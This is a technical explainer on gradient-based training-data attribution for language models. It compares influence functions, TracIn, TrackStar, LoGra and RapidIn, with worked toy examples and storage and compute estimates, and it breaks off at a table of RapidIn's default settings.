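# Estimating training-data influence from gradients: RapidIn, LoGra and their compute and disk costs

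## What an influence score measures and why gradients have to be compressed

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. A developer might use it to find which fine-tuning examples made a chatbot rude, or which documents a factual claim came from. *Influcoder* (2026) lists choosing training data, filtering out harmful examples and tracing claims to their sources among the current uses of attribution. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses it to trace a loss of safety to the data behind it. The output to be explained is called the *query*. An *influence score* is the number a method gives to one pair of training example and query. Sorting the training examples by their scores for a query puts the most likely causes at the top.

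The most direct way to get such a number is to remove the example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from this leave-one-out question but look for a shortcut, because retraining once per example is far too slow. A data set of a million examples would require a million more training runs. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, describe repeated retraining as barely practical even for small models. Removing one example also changes a large model so little that ordinary randomness in training, such as the order of the data, can hide the effect.

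Gradient-based methods keep the one model that exists and estimate the effect of an example from derivatives.

### The effect of one training step

The *loss* on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each actual next token, averaged over the text. The *per-example gradient* is the derivative of that loss with respect to every parameter. It is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each. Training code normally needs only the average of these lists over a batch. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) points out that this code never forms the separate gradient of a layer's weights for a single example, so attribution takes extra work even before the gradients are stored.

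The query also has a gradient, usually that of the loss on the output that needs explaining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) allows any single number computed from the model in place of that loss.

Write *g* for the gradient of a training example and *q* for the gradient of the query. Gradient descent on the training example, with learning rate η, moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. If L is the loss on the query, a first-order expansion gives

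L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η (q · g)

where q · g is the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. One step on the training example therefore changes the query loss by about −η times the dot product. A positive dot product means that the step made the query output more likely, a negative one that it made the output less likely. This is the basic score. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built their method TracIn on it, adding up the dot products over training or, in practice, over a few saved checkpoints. The expansion ignores terms of order η², which is harmless while steps are small. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, they found a correlation of 0.978 between the change that the dot products predicted for a step and the change that took place.

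A model with two parameters is enough to check the arithmetic. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, and its loss is half the squared error. Both parameters start at zero and every example has the target 1, so each gradient is the inputs with their signs reversed. The query has inputs (1, 2), so its loss is 0.5 and its gradient is q = (−1, −2). The learning rate is 0.01, and all the figures are calculated from this setup.

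| Training example | Inputs | Gradient g | q · g | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 3 | −0.0300 | −0.0296 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 2 | −0.0200 | −0.0198 |
| C | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.0100 | +0.0101 |

A and B help with the query, and C hurts. A scores higher than B partly because its gradient is three times as long, although B's gradient is much closer in direction to the query's (a cosine of 0.89 against 0.45). Garima and colleagues found that examples the model misclassifies have large gradients and so appear as strong influences on many unrelated queries. They filtered these examples out of their lists to see a clearer pattern.

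### Curvature: what removing an example would do

The dot product describes the effect of one training step. The influence function approximates the leave-one-out effect, which is how removing an example would change the model at the end of training, after it has also trained on all the other examples.

The derivation in Koh and Liang starts from a model at the minimum of its average training loss, where the gradients of the training examples cancel out. Now give one example a little extra weight ε. Its gradient pushes the parameters by −εg, and they move until the rest of the training data push back equally hard. For a small move δ the push back is Hδ, where H is the *Hessian*: the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Setting the two equal gives δ = −εH⁻¹g, and multiplying by the query gradient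 turns a change in parameters into a change in query loss. Removing an example from a set of n is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the removal raises the query loss by about 1/n times

influence = qᵀ H⁻¹ g

that is, query gradient, inverse Hessian, training gradient. Koh and Liang keep a minus sign in front, because they define the score by adding weight. Choe and colleagues and Heo and colleagues leave it out, so that a positive score marks an example whose removal would raise the query loss. Anyone who compares the output of two software packages should check which convention each one follows.

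The inverse Hessian divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. Where curvature is high, many other training examples constrain the parameters, so adding or removing one example has little effect. The same gradient moves the parameters much further where curvature is low, because few other examples constrain them there. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

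The toy model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the training set consists of nine copies of A and one of B. With a squared loss, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, and here it is diagonal, with entries of 8.1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. A's score falls from 3 to 3/8.1 = 0.37, and B's rises from 2 to 2/0.1 = 20. (Strictly, the formula holds at the minimum, and this model has not started training, so the reweighting is meaningful but the sizes of the scores are not.) The order reverses because removing one copy of A leaves eight others, while B is the only example of its kind.

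Garima and colleagues consider this a defect of the leave-one-out question, because the copies are influential together yet each gets a score near zero. That criticism seems fair if the aim is to find out which documents the model learned something from, but a score near zero is correct if the aim is to predict the effect of deleting one document. Web text contains many near-duplicates, so users have to decide which question they want to answer before choosing a score.

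On small models, the formula accurately predicts the effect of removing a training example. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, removed the 500 most influential images one at a time, retraining after each removal, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. When they left out the inverse Hessian on a model that tells 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, though many were harmful.

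### Damping and the Fisher matrix

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives two reasons why the derivation fails for neural networks. A large network usually has many equally good minima, so the curvature of the loss is zero in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the curvature can be negative in some directions, which reverses the sign of the score.

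The standard repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which drops the term that can make curvature negative, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains. It then adds a small positive constant λ, the *damping*, to every diagonal entry. The resulting matrix, G + λI, always has an inverse.

For the loss that language models normally train on, G equals the *Fisher matrix*, which is the average of ggᵀ, the outer product of each gradient with itself, over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. It needs no second derivatives, which makes it much easier to compute. Some methods, including Hu and colleagues', use the actual training labels instead. Heo and colleagues treat that version, the empirical Fisher, as a separate approximation.

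The damping constant λ affects the ranking. With λ = 1 in the toy example, A scores 0.33 and B 1.82, so B's lead shrinks from a factor of 54 to about 5.5. Above λ = 15.9, A overtakes B again. When λ is very large, the scores are the plain dot products divided by λ. Changing λ therefore moves the method between the influence function and the basic score, and two people who run "influence functions" with different damping may get different rankings.

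Using damping and G also changes what the score means. The formula then approximates a more local effect, which is how the trained model would respond to a little extra weight on one example, with a penalty for moving its parameters or outputs far from their current values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that earlier work had found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks when compared with retraining. According to the paper, such scores are likely to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training. Koh and Liang did get a correlation of 0.86 with retraining on a convolutional network that had not converged, using damping of 0.01, but that network had only 2,616 parameters.

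### Sixteen gigabytes per example

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues give a size of 16 GB per training example in half precision, which uses two bytes per number. Choe and colleagues give 32 GB, which matches four bytes per number. At 16 GB each, the gradients for a million examples would take up 16 petabytes. Hu and colleagues estimate that the gradients of a 1-billion-parameter model on a billion examples would take up about 4 exabytes, or 4 million terabytes.

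The curvature matrix is a bigger problem because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would take up 128 exabytes at two bytes per entry (calculated), and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the parameter count. Practical methods therefore avoid building the full matrix. They either approximate it layer by layer or compress the gradients first and compute a much smaller curvature matrix for the compressed gradients.

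LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small low-rank matrices added to them. This shortens the gradient, which covers only the added matrices. *Influcoder* bases its influence rankings on LoRA gradients.

For everything else there are two options. One is to store no training gradients and recompute them whenever queries arrive. The program first multiplies each query gradient by the inverse curvature and holds the result in memory. It then computes each training gradient in turn, takes its dot product with each of these results and discards the gradient. This avoids lossy compression of the training gradients, so it is the natural choice for a study with a few important queries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses this order on models of up to 52 billion parameters, though limited computing power restricted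 the search to a fraction of the pretraining data.

The most expensive step is the pass over the training data. Choe and colleagues equate it with roughly one epoch of training, meaning one full run through the training set, and say that for pretraining it often costs more than $1 million. Every new batch of queries requires another pass. Larger batches let more queries share each pass, but for a model with 8 billion parameters, each query's gradient takes up 16 GB of memory. A hundred queries therefore need 1.6 TB (calculated) unless their gradients are compressed too.

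The alternative is to make that pass once, compress each gradient as it appears and keep the compressed version in a *gradient store*. This works because, as Heo and colleagues note, the gradient of a training example at fixed parameters does not depend on the query. Answering a new query then takes one gradient computation and a search through the store. If compression took no compute, storing the gradients would save compute from the second batch of queries onwards. However, the stored gradients are specific to one set of parameters, so further training of the model makes them out of date. Whoever builds the store also does not know the future queries, so the compression has to preserve any information they might need.

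### Random projection

A fixed compression can work because a score needs only dot products, which random projection approximately preserves for any pair of vectors. Keeping only the largest entries of each gradient fails when a query depends on the smaller ones.

The method multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix P, which has one column per parameter and k rows, where k is the *projection dimension*. One simple way to fill P is to set each entry to +1/√k or −1/√k at random with equal probability. The store holds the k numbers in Pg, and the score of a query is the dot product of Pq and Pg.

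The query gradient (−1, −2) and A's gradient (−3, 0) have a dot product of 3. Suppose we project each to a single number using random signs. If the signs are (+1, +1), the projections are −3 and −3, with product 9. If they are (+1, −1), the projections are 1 and −3, with product −3. The other two sign patterns give the same products, 9 and −3. Each estimate is far from 3, but their average is exactly 3. In general, the projected dot product equals the true one in expectation, as long as the query and training example go through the same P. Using more rows in P amounts to averaging more of these estimates.

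The number of rows needed in the random matrix depends on the variance of the estimated dot product. *Asymmetric Random Projections* (Ryder, Karnin and Liberty, 2019) proves that this variance is at most ((q · g)² + |q|²|g|²)/k for a broad family of random matrices with k rows. For two vectors of length one that do not point in similar directions, the typical error is therefore about 1/√k, or 0.016 for 4,096 rows and 0.004 for 65,536 (calculated). The error grows in proportion to the length of each vector, so examples with large gradients have the largest errors.

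This bound does not depend on the original number of parameters. Neither does the bound in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, the classic result on the subject. *A product-CLT and its application in invariance principle of random projection* (Duan, Popescu and Zhou, 2021) states the lemma in a form that gives explicit numbers. About 11,000 coordinates are enough to keep all the distances among a million vectors correct to within 10% (calculated), whether the vectors started with a million entries or 8 billion. At 65,536 half-precision numbers per example, the compressed gradients of a million examples take up about 131 GB (calculated), compared with 16 petabytes for the full gradients.

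The typical error understates the problem for attribution, though, because users look only at the top of the list. Among a million unrelated training examples, the largest overestimate will be around five times the typical error if the errors are roughly normal. For unit-length gradients, that is 0.08 when they are compressed to 4,096 numbers and 0.02 at 65,536 (calculated). A training example whose true cosine with the query is 0.05 would stand out at 65,536 numbers, but at 4,096 some unrelated examples could score higher. Heavy compression preserves strong influences but may hide weak, widely spread ones.

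The guarantee on dot products does not cover influence scores that use curvature. Choe and colleagues give the projected influence function as (Pq)ᵀ(PHPᵀ)⁻¹(Pg), where the matrix to invert has only k rows and k columns. This makes the inversion feasible, but inverting a projected matrix is not the same as projecting an inverse, as Hu and colleagues also warn in a footnote. How well the projected score tracks the full one therefore has to be measured for each method.

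The remaining obstacle is the projection matrix P. Choe and colleagues calculate that P would take up 128 TB for a model of 8 billion parameters and a projection to about 4,000 numbers. Hu and colleagues estimate that a dense projection to 4,096 numbers per layer takes as much compute as 4,096 further epochs of training. A usable system therefore has to get the effect of a random projection without building the matrix.

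*Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, ACL 2024) presents RapidIn. This method computes each full gradient, shuffles it, compresses it more than 200,000-fold and caches the result. It can then search the cache within minutes of a query. LoGra (Choe and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published at NeurIPS 2025) projects each layer's activations and error signals during backpropagation, so it never has to form the full gradient.

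## Choosing checkpoints, optimiser correction and curvature

Building a gradient store requires first choosing a checkpoint, the layers to cover and any rescaling to apply before compression. The stored values depend on all three, so changing one later usually means another pass over the training data. Curvature is easier to revise because it can be computed from the compressed gradients once the store is full.

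### How much of the training run to use

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, takes the dot product at each of C checkpoints, multiplies it by the learning rate at that point and adds up the results:

TracIn score = η₁(q₁ · g₁) + η₂(q₂ · g₂) + … + η_C(q_C · g_C)

Here gᵢ and qᵢ are the gradients of the training example and the query at checkpoint i. The sum estimates how much the training steps on the example lowered the query loss in total.

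Every checkpoint needs its own training gradients, so logging C checkpoints takes C passes over the training data and stores C compressed gradients per example. These gradients cannot be summed before saving, because each must be multiplied by the query gradient from the same checkpoint. For a million examples at 65,536 half-precision numbers per gradient, six checkpoints take up 786 GB, compared with 131 GB for one (calculated).

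Using a different random projection for each checkpoint saves disk, though not compute, because the compression errors partly cancel in the sum and each checkpoint's gradients can therefore be compressed further. Six checkpoints compressed to about 11,000 numbers each have roughly the same relative error as one compressed to 65,536, provided the true terms are similar at all six (calculated).

Influence estimates for large language models usually use only the final checkpoint. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) describe this as the shared setting of LoGra and their other main baselines in *LoRIF*, a method for shrinking LoGra's store. The risk is that an example the model learned early may have almost no gradient left by the end of training. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) saw a possible case of this when they traced facts to web pages in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language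 Model Pretraining*. For the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 matching passages, fewer of the retrieved passages stated the fact or mentioned the right names. They attribute part of the drop to badly formed queries and suspect that early learning explains some of the rest.

### What later training does to an example's effect

TracIn also ignores how training on an example changes later updates, and using more checkpoints does not fix this. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) splits an example's effect on the final parameters into two parts. The first is the update made when the model trains on the example. The second arises because every later step then starts from slightly different parameters and so makes a different update. TracIn keeps only the first part, so it does not account for later training undoing an example's effect.

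Keeping both parts is called *unrolling*. Removing an example from step s of a run with T steps raises the final query loss by about

η_s qᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) g_s

where H_k is the Hessian of the batch at step k. Each bracket describes what one later step does to the push. In the toy model from the previous section, with nine copies of A and one of B, the curvature is 8.1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. After 100 further steps on the whole training set at a learning rate of 0.01, only 0.02% of a push on the first parameter remains, against 90% of a push on the second (calculated).

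Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, know of no use of it on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, cuts the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient, the average curvature and the learning rate as constant within each. Consider a segment of K steps at learning rate η, and a direction with curvature σ. The pushes in that direction add up to the average gradient times

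(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

and each later segment then multiplies the result by its own e^(−ηKσ), the share that survives. When curvature is high, the first expression is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function. It is close to ηK when curvature is low, which is what TracIn would give.

Bae and colleagues point out that 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK) behaves in much the same way. This is the influence function with damping, so the training run determines the damping constant λ, which people normally tune by hand. For 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001, λ would be 1 (calculated). A shorter run needs more damping because the model has had less time to move in directions of low curvature.

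SOURCE needs some saved checkpoints and the learning-rate schedule. It does not need the order of the training data, because it averages over the places in each segment of training where an example could have appeared. Bae and colleagues use six checkpoints in three segments, which takes six times as much compute as influence functions with the same curvature approximation. A version that first averages the parameters in each segment takes three times as much.

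SOURCE was tested on models of up to 120 million parameters. On models trained close to convergence, influence functions generally predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn. TracIn did better than influence functions on two models trained for only three epochs with some of the training targets corrupted. SOURCE did best in both situations. It also did well at estimating how one image data set affected the final model when the model was then trained on another. Ordinary influence functions cannot separate such stages, and many language models go through several. The main doubt about SOURCE concerns rapid change within a segment. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists stationary, independent gradients and curvature among SOURCE's assumptions, and these are hard to believe for the first few thousand steps of pretraining.

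*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for the order of the data, by estimating what would happen if an example were missing from the particular step that used it. An influence function gives two identical documents the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end.

Their program saves a compressed gradient for every example while the model trains. After training, it works backwards from the last step. For each example, it multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the part that the model would have learned anyway from later examples with similar gradients. The result is a vector, the *data value embedding*, whose dot product with a query gradient is the score. An early document about quantum computing therefore loses much of its influence if many others on the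 subject follow.

On a small digit classifier, these scores had a high rank correlation with the results of actual retraining, while influence functions had a very low one. Wang and colleagues then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. After correcting for the learning rate, they found that influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. Consistent with this pattern, a separate experiment found that choosing training data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. If the pattern holds for larger models, someone who can use only a few checkpoints should include a very early one.

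In the same experiment, both methods stored about 170 GB, but after training this one processed 668 examples per second, against 42 for LoGra. It is faster because it builds its embeddings from gradients already computed during training, whereas LoGra has to recompute every training gradient on the final model. For the same reason, it can't be used on a finished model without repeating the training run. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Wang and colleagues use it as an approximation for Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, and report that this works in practice.

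### Correcting for Adam

Adam moves the parameters along a rescaled gradient. It divides a running average of the gradient, entry by entry, by √V, where V is a running average of the squared gradient. A parameter whose gradients are always tiny therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are large. If we hold V fixed for a step and ignore the averaging of the gradient, training on an example with gradient g moves the parameters by −η g/√V, where η is the learning rate. The dot product that predicts the change in query loss is then q · (g/√V), where q is the query gradient.

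In the toy model, the average squared gradient is 8.1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. With plain gradient descent, A scores 3 and B scores 2, but with this correction A scores 1.05 and B scores 6.32 (calculated). An attribution method that ignores the optimiser could therefore rank A and B in the wrong order even for a single training step.

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, does more than reproduce Adam's step, because it divides both gradients by √V. Each term of the dot product is then divided by V, which amounts to an influence function with a curvature matrix that ignores all interactions between parameters. For the toy model, the result is exactly the influence function, with scores of 0.37 and 20.

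The full method has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every parameter except the token embeddings.
2. Divide it by √V, which comes from the saved state of the optimiser (here Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory).
3. Project it to 65,536 numbers, with the same two-sided projection as LoGra.
4. Multiply by the inverse square root of a curvature matrix computed from the projected gradients.
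5. Scale the result to length one.

The score is the dot product of two such vectors. Step 2 has to come before the projection because V applies to each parameter separately, while each projected number mixes many parameters. A user who has the model's weights but not the optimiser's state would have to estimate V from a sample of gradients.

Chang and colleagues ran this on an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole pretraining set, 160 billion tokens from the web collection C4. The stored gradients for 365 million passages took up 87 TB. Accuracy had nearly levelled off at 65,536 numbers per passage for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, but was still improving for the 8-billion-parameter model when memory ran out.

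The steps were removed one at a time to see which ones matter, in a smaller search through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for 5,415 facts. The tail-patch score is the rise in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a retrieved sentence. The mean reciprocal rank is higher when a sentence that states the fact appears nearer the top of the list of retrieved sentences.

| Division by √V | Curvature | Length one | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
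|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| no | no | yes | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| yes | mixed | yes | 0.365 | 0.90% |

Dividing by √V (the Adam step) helps when there is no other curvature correction but adds almost nothing when there is one. This makes sense if the two are versions of the same correction. The Adam step therefore looks optional for a method that already uses curvature.

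In the last row, TrackStar mixes the curvature of the training gradients with that of the query gradients, which get 90% of the weight. All the queries for a given kind of fact share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and without the mixing, many retrieved sentences only resembled the template. The mixed matrix gives less weight to what the queries have in common. However, a sentence's score for one query then depends on the other queries in the set, so scores from two different studies may not be comparable.

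### What curvature adds at equal storage

The cleanest comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who ran LoGra and a plain dot product, GradDot, on compressed gradients of the same size.

| Model | Measure | GradDot | LoGra | Store | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | LDS | 0.058 | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 210 s and 211 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | Tail-patch score | 0.411% | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 781 s and 782 s |

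The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data. Both gaps are larger than the reported margins of error, about 0.01 for LDS and 0.04 percentage points for the tail-patch score. Using curvature also adds almost no query time, because nearly all of that time is spent reading the store from disk.

LoGra's advantage is a factor of 5.4 on GPT2-small but only 1.3 on OLMo-3-7B. Part of the reason may be that the two results use different measures. A tail-patch score measures the effect of a single training step, which a dot product estimates, while LDS measures the effect of retraining, which the influence function was designed to predict. But the two rows also differ in model, data and compression. The projection shrank each side of a weight matrix 8-fold on GPT2-small and 128-fold on OLMo-3-7B, and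 the curvature matrix may contain less useful information when so few dimensions are left.

Like GradDot, RapidIn ranks by dot products and has no curvature matrix, but it rescales the gradients first, so the GradDot column does not show how well RapidIn would do. In the Wikipedia search, scaling gradients to length one without any curvature accounted for about 90% of the improvement in mean reciprocal rank between the first and third rows, and 60% of the improvement in tail-patch score (calculated). RapidIn could therefore be much better than GradDot at finding relevant examples, though it rescales gradients differently. Good retrieval does not guarantee a good LDS, however. TrackStar, which uses both curvature and normalisation, had an LDS of 0.262 on GPT2-small, below LoGra's 0.312 at the same storage. This may be because LDS adds up the scores of thousands of examples, and scaling every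 gradient to the same length removes real differences in how much each example matters.

### Examples with large gradients

The examples with large gradients that Garima and colleagues filtered out of their lists are a problem for language models too. When Liu and Yang tried to trace personal details in a model's output to the documents that contained them, the highest scores kept going to examples in which a few tokens had very large gradients. When they removed such examples and retrained, the parameters sometimes changed little or not at all. They also measured the error of the estimates directly on a digit classifier and found that it grew in proportion to the length of the gradient, so large gradients produce the least reliable scores as well as the highest.

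The problem gets worse with more data, because a larger collection contains more outliers. In Chang and colleagues' tests, an earlier projection method, TRAK, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with about 300 candidate sentences per fact, but only 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this to the lack of normalisation and to TRAK's use of a different output function in place of the loss. On C4, an unnormalised dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, because TrackStar sums the gradients of all the tokens in a passage. The unnormalised version had a tail-patch score of 0.04%, which normalisation alone raised to 1.95%.

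The simplest cure is to divide the score by the lengths of both gradients, which gives their cosine. (Dividing by the query's length does not affect the order for that query.) *Relative influence*, or RelatIF, applies the same idea to influence functions. It looks for the example that changes the query most for a given amount of total change to the model. If that total is the change in the parameters, the score becomes

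qᵀH⁻¹g / |H⁻¹g|

If it is the change in the overall loss, the divisor is the square root of the example's *self-influence*, gᵀH⁻¹g, which is the score the example would get with itself as the query. Scaling a curvature-corrected gradient to length one, as TrackStar does, gives the same ranking. According to Chang and colleagues, Choe and colleagues also normalise this way, and the third row of the Wikipedia table corresponds to LoGra.

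In RapidIn, Lin and colleagues scale each layer's gradient to length one before compression if the model was trained without weight decay or similar regularisation. They treat the query's gradient the same way, so the score is a sum of cosines, one per layer. This prevents any example or layer from dominating the score just because its gradient is large. However, a layer whose gradient is nearly zero, and perhaps mostly noise, counts as much as the layer where most of the learning happened.

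These choices can give very different scores in the toy model. The scores below use no damping and are again for nine copies of A and one of B. The layer-wise row treats each parameter as a layer.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 3 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Layer-wise normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| One Adam step | 1.05 | 6.32 |
| Influence function | 0.37 | 20 |
| Influence, divided by root of self-influence | 0.35 | 6.32 |
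| Influence, divided by length of H⁻¹g | 1 | 2 |

Whether to normalise depends on the purpose. A long document that repeats a claim fifty times may have had more effect than a short one, so someone who wants to predict the effect of deleting it should not normalise. Liu and Yang also object that RelatIF's constraint has no theoretical justification. However, Chang and colleagues found that normalised lists raised the probability of the right answer more than unnormalised ones did, even though the test does not penalise other changes to the model. They conclude that normalisation mainly removes noise, which seems right for retrieval.

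It does not remove the problem entirely. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", TrackStar's third result was a page that repeatedly states that an entry is only available in English and other languages. Liu and Yang instead normalise each token's gradient before summing the gradients. On a test with made-up personal data, this improved tracing accuracy by 21% to 74% over the best existing method, depending on the model. The normalisation has to happen during logging, because a store with one gradient per example no longer contains the separate token gradients.

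### Which layers to include

Leaving out layers saves disk space, and leaving out the earliest ones also shortens the backward pass. TrackStar uses every layer except the token embeddings, while some earlier methods used only the embeddings or only the last layer. Choe and colleagues project the layers that multiply their input by a weight matrix, which make up most of a language model. With LoRA fine-tuning, the choice is only among the added matrices.

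With LoGra, logging too many layers is safer than logging too few. LoGra compresses gradients and computes curvature separately for each layer, so its score is a sum over layers and a user can drop some of them at query time. RapidIn shuffles the whole gradient before compressing it, so a user cannot separate the layers afterwards.

### Where RapidIn and LoGra stand

RapidIn's score is a dot product like TracIn's, but the published code does not sum it over checkpoints in a single run. The configuration file in the code repository, *RapidIn* by huawei-lin, accepts one model and at most one LoRA adapter, and the worked example uses one finished adapter for Llama-2-7B. To get TracIn's sum, a user would have to log each checkpoint separately, multiply each checkpoint's scores by its learning rate and add up the results.

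| Choice | RapidIn | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | one per run | the final one |
| Correction for Adam | none | none |
| Curvature | none | yes, one matrix per layer |
| Normalisation | per layer, before compression | by self-influence, can be changed later |
| Layers | mixed together in the store | stored separately |

RapidIn's lack of curvature is the easiest of its choices to change after logging. With 65,536 numbers per example, a curvature matrix would take 17 GB at four bytes per entry (calculated), which fits on one large GPU. The matrix would describe the normalised gradients rather than the original ones, so the result would not estimate the influence function, and whether it improves the ranking would have to be tested.

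## Compressing and caching gradients with RapidIn

RapidIn's logging pass, which Lin and colleagues call caching, compresses each training example's gradient into a short vector, called a *RapidGrad*, and saves it. In the retrieval stage, RapidIn compresses the query's gradient the same way and takes its dot product with each saved RapidGrad.

### From gradient to RapidGrad

Lin and colleagues process each training example in six steps:

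1. Run the model on the example and backpropagate the loss to get the full gradient.
2. Divide each layer's part of the gradient by its length, as described in the previous section.
3. Join the layers into one long vector and shuffle its entries.
4. Multiply each entry by a random sign, +1 or −1.
5. Cut the vector into groups of equal size and add up the entries in each group.
6. Save the sums, which are the RapidGrad.

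RapidIn uses the same shuffle and the same set of signs for all training examples and queries. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a RapidGrad of 65,536 numbers, each sum covers about 107,000 gradient entries (calculated).

As in any random projection, the random signs keep the score correct on average. Take a group of two entries, g₁ and g₂ for the training example and q₁ and q₂ for the query, with signs s₁ and s₂. The product of the two sums is

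(s₁g₁ + s₂g₂)(s₁q₁ + s₂q₂) = g₁q₁ + g₂q₂ + s₁s₂(g₁q₂ + g₂q₁)

The first two terms are the true dot product, and the last one averages out to zero.

The shuffle keeps the error small. Without it, each group would cover neighbouring parameters, often from a single weight matrix. If a gradient were concentrated in one part of the network, a few groups would contain nearly all of it and the rest would be wasted. In the worst case, with the whole gradient in one group, the error would be as large as if the RapidGrad had only one number.

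Li and Li (2023), in *OPORP*, analyse the same kind of compression for vectors in general and show that the random multipliers have to be +1 or −1. Normally distributed multipliers work about as well in an ordinary random projection, but here they leave an error that does not shrink however many groups there are. Each gradient entry goes into only one group, so its product with the query's entry is multiplied by the square of a single random number. That square is always 1 if the multiplier is +1 or −1, but it varies if the multiplier is normally distributed, and nothing averages out the variation.

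### Shuffling without a full permutation

A full random permutation needs a list of every entry's new position. With 7 billion entries, some positions are too large for four-byte integers. At eight bytes each, the list takes up 56 GB, four times as much as the gradient in half precision (calculated). Li and Li consider a stored permutation practical up to about a billion entries and suggest hashing beyond that.

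RapidIn instead arranges the vector in a grid and repeatedly shuffles whole rows and whole columns. A square grid for 7 billion entries has about 84,000 rows and 84,000 columns. Each round needs two lists of about 84,000 positions, and the lists for 20 rounds take up only 13 MB (calculated).

A reimplementation should change the shape of the grid between rounds, because any series of row and column shuffles on a fixed grid has the same effect as one row shuffle followed by one column shuffle.

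Suppose a model has two layers of four parameters each, and we want a RapidGrad of two numbers, so we need to divide the parameters into two groups. We write positions 1 to 8 in two rows of four, swap the rows and reorder the columns, which gives 7, 5, 8, 6, 3, 1, 4, 2. If we cut this list in half, each group still contains exactly one layer, and reordering the rows and columns of the same grid again can't change that. We therefore write the list in four rows of two, swap the middle rows and then swap the columns. The order is now 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 2, 4, and each half contains two entries from each layer.

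| Step | Training example | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient by layer | (3, 0, 0, 4) and (1, 1, −1, 1) | (4, 0, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| Each layer scaled to length one | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Shuffled | 0.5, −0.5, 0.6, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Signs + − + − + + − − | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.8 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.8, −0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
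| Sums of four (the RapidGrad) | (1.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 1.0) |

The estimated score is 1.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.52, while the true dot product of the normalised gradients is 0.98. Averaging the estimate over all 256 possible sets of signs gives exactly 0.98. The typical error is 1.17 (calculated), which is larger than the true score, so two numbers are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Neither stage uses curvature, so the score describes the effect of a training step rather than of removing an example.

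### Default settings and the noise they imply

The code repository by huawei-lin runs caching and retrieval as two runs of one program with different configuration files. These are the settings most likely to matter:

| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `RapidGrad: enable` | off | whether the program compresses gradients at all |
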